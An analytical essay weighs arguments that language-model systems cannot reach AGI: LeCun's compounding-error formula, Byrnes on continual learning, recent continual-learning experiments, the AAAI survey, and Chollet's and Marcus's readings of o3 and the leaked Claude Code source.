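With a per-token error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is right with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and a 1,000-token answer with probability $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$, or about one in 23,000. Better training only postpones the problem, because every tenfold increase in length requires a tenfold lower error rate. To get a 1,000-token answer right half the time, a model needs an error rate below 0.07%.

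The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. One problem is that errors cluster. Suppose a model answers a hundred requests that each need 1,000 tokens. It makes no errors on ninety of them and errs at 10% of tokens on the ten hard ones. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it gets ninety answers right, where the formula would lead us to expect none.

A model can also notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose it leaves the right track with probability $e$ at each token and, while off track, returns with probability $r$ at each token. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track at the end settles at $r/(r+e)$, which is 91% when $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$. If $r$ is zero, the model reduces to LeCun's formula and the chance approaches zero.

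The outcome therefore depends on $r$, which varies with the task. In the book-shuffling example, a model that writes down one wrong arrangement will apply every later instruction to the wrong row of books, and nothing in the later steps will reveal the mistake. When a model writes a program that fails its tests, however, it can detect from the failure that something went wrong. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also rewards answers that end correctly after a wrong turn, which can teach a model to recover from mistakes.

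Systems that win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad write proofs and working far longer than 1,000 tokens, which would be close to impossible if one token in every hundred were an unrecoverable error. Either their error rate is far lower or they correct their errors. A defender of the formula could assume a smaller $e$, but without an independent measurement of $e$, the formula can fit any result.

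The argument also fails to favour LeCun's own design. A world model makes errors too, and they accumulate when it predicts many steps ahead, since each prediction starts from the one before. His planner limits this by taking one action, observing the result and planning again. This raises $r$, but so does having a language model run its code and read the error message. The argument therefore applies to long stretches of unchecked work, whichever core does it.

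### Byrnes on copying a learner

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that people who hope to add continual learning to language models have underestimated what it is. Byrnes grants that the models capture a great deal of knowledge and that what they do with it is neither shallow nor mere parroting, so his objection doesn't depend on their making mistakes.

His central examples are the deep Q network that learned to play Atari games in 2013, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the human brain. Each has a way to choose the next action and a rule that permanently changes its weights so that later choices are better. Each can start from almost nothing and reach expert level by building on what it has already learned. Each can also work out things that nobody has shown it, as AlphaZero did when it learned without expert games to copy and as people did when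 they invented mathematics.

By that standard, a lot of work on "continual learning" addresses the smaller problem of a model losing track of information. Longer contexts and better notes help with this, but no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a leading expert. As Byrnes puts it, "there is no context window that can turn GPT-2 into GPT-5."

Next, pretraining is in his view a form of imitation. The network is trained on what people wrote and learns to write the same in the same circumstances. He had earlier contrasted this with how people learn from others. If Alice hears Bob say something strange, she doesn't start saying it herself whenever the same situation comes up. She may predict that Bob would say it and still think he is wrong.

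Suppose a transformer is trained to predict a deep Q network's next move as the network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays the game itself. It may play well. Over the next ten million moves, the Q network would keep improving until it used strategies that were not in the transformer's training data. Byrnes says the transformer would not, even if all ten million moves fit in its context.

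His reason is that training can only find procedures that a transformer can carry out. An ideal imitator that could consider every computable procedure would find the Q network's learning rule and run it. Training a transformer finds whichever set of frozen weights comes closest. Those weights would have to reproduce, in temporary activity alone, what the Q network achieves by changing its own weights millions of times. The only practical way to learn the result of millions of such changes is to run code that makes them, which means running a learning algorithm rather than imitating one.

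He illustrates the limit with a man called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and it can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, because the training data contain plenty of writing by people who know some. It can't imitate how Joe learns during that month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years on a field that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether reinforcement learning or written steps get around it

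Several readers pointed out that today's models are not pure imitators, because they also undergo a lot of reinforcement learning. Byrnes answered that he also makes a more general claim, that no training method can produce a network that keeps learning once its weights are frozen. Reinforcement learning changes how developers arrive at the weights, but the network faces the same task after they are frozen. A commenter argued that a transformer $D$ layers deep can carry out at most about $D$ successive steps of learning in one pass, whether its weights were set by imitation, reinforcement or any other method. On this view the post is mistitled, because the limit comes from the architecture rather than from imitation.

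Byrnes says in a footnote that his argument still holds if one pass through the network is replaced with 10,000 passes and a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem seems to contradict him, because a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any polynomial-time computation, including a million steps of Q-learning. Byrnes accepts this in principle. He says a model could simulate a Turing machine token by token without understanding what the machine was doing, but that no real system will learn that way.

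He is surely right about a literal simulation. A million updates to a network with a million weights means writing $10^{12}$ numbers, far more than the 256,000 tokens of context mentioned earlier. But a model would only need some way of improving with experience that works about as well as copying the Q network number by number, and the size of the literal simulation is weak evidence of how hard that is to find.

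Experiments on small problems have tested whether a network can learn how to learn by training on records of another system's learning, an approach called in-context reinforcement learning. One reader offered *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample to the post, saying that the trained network in that paper could learn simple control tasks very different from its training task while its weights stayed fixed. Byrnes asked whether the network ever performed much better than its teacher had in the training records, and the reader pointed to a graph in which it seemed to. Byrnes replied that the network had probably trained on a much longer record than the graph showed. If you watch a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game boss and then beat it yourself in two, you have learned how to beat that boss, but not necessarily how to learn. The reader agreed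 that he had misread the graph, but still thought, with less confidence, that the results on new tasks showed the network had learned more than how to do its training task.

Byrnes proposed a better experiment, in which the student trains only on a record that stops while the teacher is still improving, and is then tested to see whether it goes on to do better than anything it saw. He knew of no paper that reported such a result. Another reader built a toy version with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. It learned to imitate 50 steps of a standard method for choosing among slot machines, and went on learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that such a result is possible, but the task takes little more than keeping a tally. OmniRL, an open-source system that trains on artificial tasks and then adapts to new kinds, is a more serious attempt,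 although the reader who recommended it said it still doesn't beat decent agents trained for each task in the ordinary way.

### The linear algebra test

Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers would train a language model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He strongly predicts that the model will fail, and notes that nobody has done the experiment.

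He expects this because the ideas depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to somebody who doesn't know what a matrix is, and the sentence that explains matrices uses other unfamiliar terms. A student learns as she reads, so after some weeks she finds the first page easy. The model rereads the whole book for every token it writes, with the same weights and the same number of layers to get from "matrix" to "eigenvector". Its own notes don't help, because on the next pass they are just more text it can't understand.

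A commenter disagreed with the last step, arguing that the model might work out what a matrix is and write an explanation that its own early layers can absorb quickly. The next pass would start from that explanation and could go further, so understanding would build up in the text. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit it, and to look for another when it notices it is confused. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that he doubted any text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra.

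The two disagree about a factual question, whether such a text exists for some model that people could build. They agree that current models would probably fail, and the commenter conceded that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to get the ability. He also doubted that the test sets the right standard, because AI research already has well-developed concepts and a system might automate much of it while inventing few new ones.

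Until somebody runs the test, the indirect evidence is hard to interpret. Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would be odd if a model could learn any subject from its context. He adds that models do worst in unusual private codebases, full of connections that appear nowhere on the internet. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models learn from context, though less well than from training.

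One reader worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, which involve at least some learning about unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that these tasks don't require learning, because a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of reading day and night, could do them by recombining things they already knew. He may be right, but whenever a model does something new, we can always say that its training had prepared it. The linear algebra test is valuable because the experimenter decides beforehand what to leave out of the training.

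### What happens when developers try to add it

Byrnes counts code that keeps changing a model's weights as it works, for example by training the model on its own best output, as a genuine continual-learning algorithm. He doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way, but he treats that as a separate question and warns readers not to take his post as proof that language models can't reach superintelligence. When a reader cited a recent success in mathematics, he objected that it relied on a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. He added that time would tell.

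The industry is also divided over continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been more hopeful, and Byrnes criticises him for suggesting that longer contexts might be enough.

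Companies currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, stresses that the model is frozen, so conversations with users don't change the released weights. Attempts to change this differ mainly in where they store what the model learns.

**Written notes.** The simplest method leaves the weights alone and lets the model keep a file of lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this method in an agent that carried out tasks in simulated phone apps and rewrote its whole file after each one. One rewrite cut the file from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. The paper proposes storing lessons as separate entries and editing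 them one at a time, and reports an average gain of 10.6% on agent tasks over strong alternatives.

So notes do make an agent better at its job, and it forgot things largely because its notes were badly organized. Byrnes would reply with his example of Grog, an imaginary man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of facts from a thousand modern textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog can look up a rule about pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser is. Notes help a model that already understands the subject, as language models very often do. The phone-app experiment doesn't show what happens when they don't.

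**Repeated fine-tuning.** Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), had a model write its own study material. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and is fine-tuned on the result. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards study material that leads to better answers. The model got 32.7% of the questions right before fine-tuning, and only 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage alone. With SEAL it reached 47.0%, slightly more than with study material written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

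When the researchers fed the model one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell, though they didn't collapse. New updates were overwriting old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A system that forgets earlier lessons as it learns new ones can't build the growing body of knowledge that Byrnes describes.

**Memory modules.** Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to reduce this forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their model contains a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. When new facts arrive, training changes only the slots that those facts activate much more than ordinary text does. The researchers taught the model new facts and then tested it on an older set of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights lowered the score on those questions by 89%. LoRA, a common method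 that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, lowered it by 71%. The sparse method lowered it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

The drop in forgetting from 89% to 11% suggests that forgetting is at least partly an engineering problem, and that solving it may not require a different core. But the facts were answers to trivia questions, which don't build on one another. A thousand such answers are closer to what Byrnes calls information than to what he calls knowledge.

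In **test-time training**, a model keeps training while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), had a network with three billion weights keep adjusting some of them to predict the document it was reading. It used longer context as well as a standard transformer did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster because it didn't have to look back at all the earlier text. But it was much worse than the transformer at retrieving exact details from far back. The weight changes are meant to help the model digest one long document and don't have to outlast it.

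| Method | Where the new learning goes | What tends to get lost | Effect on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | A text file | Entries, when the model rewrites the file | None; adds something around it |
| SEAL | The network's weights | Earlier passages | Keeps it and goes on training it |
| Sparse memory | A few slots in a memory table | Little, in the test reported | Keeps most of it, with a new kind of layer |
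| Test-time training | Some of the weights, while reading | Exact details | Keeps it, but changes how it handles context |

All four keep the language model, starting with a network that has learned to predict text and adding a way to store what comes later. Readers of Byrnes's post also brought up Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network processes a document and produces the weight changes at once, without the usual fine-tuning. Byrnes called the ideas "cool" but said they were not what he meant by continual learning.

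Companies can also use a model's experience to train the next one. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom considers the case in which Anthropic collects successful Claude Code sessions and trains a new version of the model on them every month. nathom thinks this might produce very powerful coding agents but refuses to call it continual learning. One of Byrnes's readers described a slower version. A context of ten million tokens holds about as much as a teacher says in a year, so a model could rely on its context for some months, until the next training run put the successful results into the weights. Another reader argued that ChatGPT has clearly learned from its mistakes, if we treat the product as one thing over several generations. That may be good enough for a user. But engineers choose the lessons and run the training, so the product's success is weak evidence that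 the model could learn this way without them.

The experiments therefore support a position between the two sides. Developers can already make a language model retain new facts and useful advice, and have sharply reduced one kind of forgetting. No model in these studies built one unfamiliar idea on another over a long period, which Byrnes says language models can't do. A critic of his post, who had long argued that learning in context would not be enough, admitted that this view had on the whole made their predictions worse. The critic now leaned towards betting that small changes would be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning.

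If methods like SEAL do suffice, it will be hard to say whether Byrnes was wrong. He expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning and that it will look like an ordinary program that updates weights. That description fits SEAL as well as it fits a brain-like system with no language model in it. Byrnes's post argues against frozen weights. To make the case for a different core, he would also have to argue that continued training of a language model won't get far.

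### What the AAAI survey measured

People who doubt that language models will lead to AGI often cite a survey published in March 2025. AAAI had asked its community about the topics of its panel report, and 475 people responded. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. Universities can rarely afford to train the largest models, as the report notes, so many respondents had not worked on scaling themselves. They may therefore be less informed about it, or less invested in it.

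The 76% probably isn't a share of all 475 respondents either, because people chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI, and 36% those for the chapter on perceptions of AI. That chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns readers to keep the self-selection in mind. If between 31% and 55% answered the question about AGI, the 76% majority is roughly 110 to 200 people.

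A bigger difficulty is that respondents may have understood "current AI approaches" in different ways. TechSpot reported the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* turned it into a question about language models. The original phrase is broader than The Decoder's version, since it includes other kinds of AI, and vaguer than TechSpot's. Two respondents who expected AGI from a language model with better memory and a planner could have given opposite answers, one "unlikely" because this involves more than scaling, the other "likely" because memory and planning were already current approaches.

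The report gives some support to the second reading. It describes fine-tuning, retrieval and tools such as calculators as methods already in use, and mentions "large reasoning models" as active research. But the panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models had only just appeared, so respondents can't have had much experience with them.

Another answer in the survey may show what many of the sceptics had in mind. When asked how large a share of symbolic methods (explicit rules and logic, as opposed to learned weights) human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half, and 24.8% said three-quarters or more. AAAI also found that 76.9% considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning. These respondents wanted more than a bigger network, but not necessarily a different core. They might be satisfied with either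 a language model that calls a logic program or a logic program that calls a language model.

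## The case that the successful systems are already something else

Some researchers who wanted more symbolic methods in AI think developers have already added them. They think the best recent systems succeeded because they stopped being pure language models, and that this success supports the sceptics. François Chollet made a similar argument about o3 in December 2024, as did Gary Marcus about Claude Code in April 2026. Both had criticised language models long before, so we can compare their predictions with what they said afterwards.

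### Chollet's stored programs

Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks meant to test how well a solver adapts to unfamiliar tasks. In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to draw a line between the single blue squares and turn any rectangle it crosses blue. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers shouldn't help much.

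In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. Each program is a way of transforming an input, held in the model's weights. The model retrieves the program that matches a prompt and applies it, which can produce very skilled work on tasks that resemble the training data. But when no stored program fits, Chollet argues, the model can't combine several into a new one. It might have separate programs for drawing a line, finding what the line crosses and changing a colour, and still fail the puzzle with the blue squares because it requires all three.

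His main evidence was language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, got 5%. Simple programs that tried one combination of operations after another had reached up to 50% years earlier. Language models usually received the grids as text, which may have put them at a disadvantage, but their scores had barely risen after four years of building larger models.

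Chollet preferred program search guided by deep learning. In this approach, a computer generates candidate programs, runs them on the example grids and keeps any that reproduce every example. With 100 basic operations there are ten billion programs five steps long, so the computer uses a neural network to choose which to try first. In August 2024, four months before o3, Chollet argued in a talk that language models would not scale to AGI and recommended combining deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs.

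### The o3 result and Chollet's reading of it

ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, tested a preview version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. It scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, at about $4,560 a puzzle. Its predecessor, o1, had solved about a third of the puzzles. Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He didn't consider o3 an AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

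OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. By December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could also reach 81% on another private set of puzzles, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 no longer required a system like o3.

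Chollet said "we can only speculate" about how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps as AlphaZero searches through possible moves, with a second model judging which ones looked promising. A chain of thought then acts as a program written in ordinary language, and the network carries it out. On this reading, o3 could assemble a new program for a new task, which he had said language models couldn't do.

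He listed two differences between o3 and the program search he had recommended. First, a computer can run a program written in code on the example grids and check the output. It can't run a chain of thought that way, so another model has to evaluate it, and that evaluation may fail on unfamiliar problems. Second, he wrote that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

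These differences are large. Program search is appealing largely because candidates can be checked by running them, which exposes wrong programs. To his credit, Chollet pointed out that o3 lacked this check, but its absence also means that the system he had recommended and the one he thought he saw had less in common than their shared name suggests.

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, linked to Chollet's analysis and added that he wasn't sure whether o3 and o1 still qualified as language models. He thought there was clearly much more going on than next-token prediction. People sometimes attribute to Chollet the claim that o3 is no longer a language model, but Chollet wrote only that o3 had fixed "the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm", which leaves open whether o3 still belongs to that paradigm.

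### Whether o3 really searched

"Search" can mean several things here. Within one chain of thought, a model can abandon a failed idea and try another. A program can also sample many separate chains and choose among their answers, for example by taking the most common one. In a tree search like AlphaZero's, a program keeps many partial attempts, uses a second model to score them, and extends the most promising. Chollet's comparison with AlphaZero and his guess about a second model both suggest a tree search, which would take o3 furthest from an ordinary language model.

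ARC Prize's figures allow a rough check. On the unpublished puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens in the cheap setting and 5.7 billion in the expensive one, or about 56,000 per sample in both. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, samples were shorter in the expensive setting, at about 23,000 tokens against 46,000 in the cheap one. The extra money therefore paid for more samples, not longer ones, as we would expect if a program drew many chains of thought and chose among the answers. But the figures don't rule out a tree search within each sample.

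They do weaken one of Chollet's arguments. He said o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle in its high-compute setting because the search had to explore an enormous number of paths. In the low-compute setting, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, spread over six samples, and still solved three-quarters of the puzzles.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a simpler account on X on the day of the announcement. He wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. He didn't explain how the test turned 1,024 samples into an answer, which probably involved some selection step outside the network. But if he was right about the rest, the main change from o1 to o3 was more training, and Chollet's conclusion that "architecture is everything" doesn't follow from the result.

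A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much fuller account of a similar system in its report on R1. The researchers took a pretrained language model and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it any worked solutions. They called the result R1-Zero. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Its chains of thought grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider earlier steps.

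The DeepSeek researchers had also tried tree search and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. A text can continue in vastly more ways at each step than a board game can, and the researchers found it hard to train a network to judge a half-finished answer. They added that their failure didn't mean the method could never work.

The R1 report establishes that a language model can learn to try, check and revise its ideas without any tree search in its training. R1-Zero also learned this without expert solutions to copy, so even if o3 depended on human-labelled chains of thought, such systems don't need them. This made R1-Zero more like AlphaZero than Chollet had thought o3 was, though its lack of tree search made it less like AlphaZero. The report doesn't show how OpenAI built o3. R1 and R1-Zero both scored only about 15% on ARC-AGI-1, so o3 may have had something they lacked, whether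 that was tree search, more training or its practice on ARC puzzles.

Some readers complained that Chollet never admitted to being wrong and instead described o3 as a fundamentally new kind of system. Others answered that he had criticised the scaling-up of pretraining, and that it was misleading to count o3 as more of the same. The second group has the stronger case on his narrower claim, that making GPT-4 bigger would not solve these puzzles, since o3 was not simply a bigger GPT-4. But his broader claim, that language models would not scale to AGI, looks weaker if further training gave a language model the ability he had said it lacked.

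### Marcus on hybrids

Marcus has argued for thirty years for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code or other symbol manipulation. He reviews his record in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025). In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that an intelligent system needs variables and operations on them, as in algebra; structured representations that distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse"; and records that distinguish individuals from kinds. He says he warned there that networks without such records would overgeneralise, producing what people now call hallucinations.

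In 2018 Gary Marcus suggested combining deep learning, which was good at perception, with symbolic systems, which were good at inference and abstraction. He wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many". In 2020 he described hybrids as the first part of a longer programme that also included knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. His 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that more training data and computation alone would not fix reasoning errors and hallucinations, but that a hybrid might.

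Prominent researchers disagreed with Marcus. By his account, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in 2018 that building hybrids was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. It also quotes Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, as saying that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". If hybrids do well, that is evidence against these views.

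By 2025 Marcus thought neurosymbolic systems were doing well. Models such as o3 could write Python code and have an ordinary interpreter run it, which in his view was enough to make them neurosymbolic. Chollet agrees and has called this definition universally accepted. As evidence of the systems' success, Marcus cites a graph from xAI's launch of Grok 4, which scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general benchmark, when it could use tools. He also cites results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving rings between pegs. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models broke down at eight rings when they had to write out every move, and another group got much better results by having models write code instead.

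These comparisons support the claim that tools help, but not Marcus's further suggestion that much of the recent progress came from better use of symbolic tools rather than scaling, because a model also has to be good enough to write the right program. Marcus acknowledges this when he says that the model produces buggy code on problems unlike its training examples.

Marcus and Chollet put o3 in a new class for different reasons. Marcus credits the code that o3 runs, while Chollet credits a search through chains of thought and lists the lack of executable programs as a limitation. Part of the difference is that Chollet was writing about the December preview and Marcus about a later product with a code interpreter. Evidence for one explanation still isn't evidence for the other, so a reader who takes both as confirmation that sceptics were right about o3 is combining two separate claims.

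Marcus's class of systems that are no longer pure language models is also very broad. He writes that GPT-2 was pure but GPT-4 "probably wasn't", because he suspects that OpenAI used symbolic filters in its safety measures. He also counts using explicit rules to generate training data as borrowing from symbolic AI. But a word filter can block an answer without helping the network find one. If a filter is enough to change the class, almost any chatbot on sale qualifies, and the success of such systems is very little evidence of whether symbols help with reasoning.

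### What the leaked file does

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update had included a debugging file. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, took the code as proof that Claude Code was "NOT a pure LLM". He pointed to a 3,167-line "kernel" in a file called `print.ts`, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He wrote that the kernel did pattern matching, and that Anthropic had built it in the style of classical symbolic AI because language models are too erratic when the patterns have to be right.

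*The Snake That Ate Itself*, an article that complains about the quality of the code, gives the same figures for one overgrown function inside `print.ts`. A programmer who went through that function found code for handling user interruptions, limiting the rate of requests, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, loading plugins, switching between models and connecting to outside tools. He thought it should have been eight to ten separate modules. None of these jobs involves recognising patterns that a language model would otherwise have to recognise.

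The programmer's list also includes "the agent run loop", which sounds more like a kernel. But *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), a longer study of the leaked code, places the central loop in another file, the 1,729-line `query.ts`. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* also places it there and says the loop serves both interactive sessions and the `--print` option, which runs Claude Code without its interactive screen. `print.ts` probably manages the `--print` sessions, judging by its name, and relies on the shared loop for the main work.

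Suppose a user asks Claude Code to repair a program that fails a test. The loop first shortens the stored conversation if it has grown too long, then sends it to the language model. The model might reply with a request to read a file. The loop checks that the request is permitted, reads the file, and calls the model again with the contents. The next reply might contain a request to make an edit, and the one after that a request to run the test. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no such request.

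This process has many fixed rules. The program lets the model read several files at once but applies edits one at a time. It can stop a session if the model has continued three times and is producing fewer than 500 new tokens each time. A user can also add a rule that runs the tests whenever the model tries to finish and sends any failure back to the model. But the model, not the rules, forms a theory of what is wrong with the user's program, chooses which file to read and writes the repair.

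This is quite unlike the older architecture Soar, whose rules contain the knowledge for solving the problem. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus describe the neurosymbolic approach as combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. By that description, 486 branches are not enough to make a system neurosymbolic, because an IF-THEN statement that decides whether to retry a failed login is symbolic only in the way that all software is. An ordinary web browser has many thousands of IF-THEN statements.

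Marcus briefly mentions a better argument for the same conclusion. When the model runs code, a symbolic system performs an important part of the task. In our example, the test suite checks the repair by exact rules, and its result doesn't depend on the model's assessment of the repair. That makes Claude Code neurosymbolic in the broad sense that he and Chollet use, regardless of how long `print.ts` is.

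Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed the same source in *Dive into Claude Code*. The introduction to their repository classes 1.6% of the code as AI decision logic and the other 98.4% as deterministic infrastructure. These figures exclude the network itself, because its weights stay on a server to which the leaked program sends requests. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the problem solving happens in the network, and they support Marcus less strongly than they seem to.

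The size of the file isn't much evidence of a deliberate design either, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess". Anthropic's lead engineer for Claude Code said in December 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it over the previous month. If this is even roughly true of the whole project, a language model wrote much of the code that Marcus presents as Anthropic's remedy for the unreliability of language models.

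The leak did include one example of the pattern matching Marcus describes. Claude Code uses a short list of swear words and complaints to detect that a user is frustrated, without calling the language model. Defenders of the choice said that matching words is faster and cheaper than calling the model again. That is a good engineering reason, but Marcus's reason was reliability.

His causal claim, that Claude Code is "better because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling, needs still more support, since a file listing can't show which of the two made it better. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied eleven coding harnesses and found that the reported results for one with about 100 lines were in the same range as those for far larger ones. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well without Claude Code's editing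 tools as with them.

*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which Marcus wrote a day later, describes an experiment that is a stronger example of what he wants. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University joined neural networks to a symbolic planner, which plans using explicit rules, for a robot version of the Tower of Hanoi. The hybrid solved the three-block puzzle 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. None of the neural models could solve a four-block version they had not seen before, but the hybrid solved it 78% of the time. Marcus notes that the researchers built the system for this one purpose, so it is good evidence about planning but only weak evidence about general intelligence.

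### Whether Marcus retreated

One online commenter accused Marcus of a "motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under pressure. The commenter said Marcus had spent years calling language models the wrong approach, and was now saying that a language model that calls a code interpreter was what he had wanted all along. Another commenter replied with the 2018 passage about one tool among many, which Marcus also quotes in his defence.

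The passage is good evidence against the charge that Marcus invented his support for hybrids after the fact. He plainly asked for them in 2018, when leading figures in the field were ridiculing the idea. He also welcomes the AI companies' use of harnesses, and has more recently denied that he regards it as a failure.

But the passage doesn't show that he made only the modest claim. In the 2025 essay he approvingly quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who summarises his 2019 book *Rebooting AI* as saying that no amount of data or computation would let neural networks understand causes. This stronger claim is about the networks themselves, so adding a code interpreter doesn't confirm it. To repair a program, the model has to work out what is causing the fault. If it does so reliably, that is evidence against the stronger claim, even if the model also uses tools.

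Marcus (2024) went further that July in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, writing that generative AI, and ChatGPT in particular, "will soon flame out", though it wouldn't disappear completely. Less than two years later, he called a product containing a generative model the biggest advance since the language model. He can argue that the symbolic parts made the difference, but readers in 2024 would hardly have taken his words as a forecast that generative models would do well once they had tools.

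Marcus has been more consistent about AGI. In 2025 he wrote that adding a code interpreter to a language model was useful, but that AGI would need much closer integration and further breakthroughs. In 2026 he still called hybrids only a starting point and wrote that Claude Code was "obviously not AGI". If Marcus has retreated, it is only on how far systems built around language models would get.

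### Which predictions could have failed

| Prediction | What would have counted against it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, before o3: making models like GPT-4 bigger won't solve ARC-AGI-1 | A high score from a larger model with the same kind of training | No such score up to GPT-4o; o3 had further training |
| Chollet, before o3: program search guided by deep learning is the best path to AGI | Hard to say, unless "program" means executable code | Unsettled, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how o3 worked |
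| Chollet, after o3: the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, may hold o3 below 30% | A score of 30% or more | About 4% for the cheaper version in an early, partial test |
| Marcus, 2018: combining networks with symbols may be the right move | Hybrids that did no better than networks alone | Tools raised scores on many tasks |
| Marcus, 2022: more data and computation alone won't cure hallucinations and reasoning errors | A larger pretrained model without these faults | The faults persisted, but he set no threshold for a cure |
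| Marcus, 2024: generative AI "will soon flame out" | Continued success, though "soon" has no date | Marcus praised a system built on it in 2026 |

Chollet's claim about larger models is the clearest success in the table. He named a benchmark and a method, and a company could have refuted the claim by training a bigger model. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that a revised theory should predict something new, and Chollet's revised account of o3 did so with its forecast about ARC-AGI-2. That forecast was about o3, so the much higher scores of later models don't count against it, and its success isn't evidence about those models.

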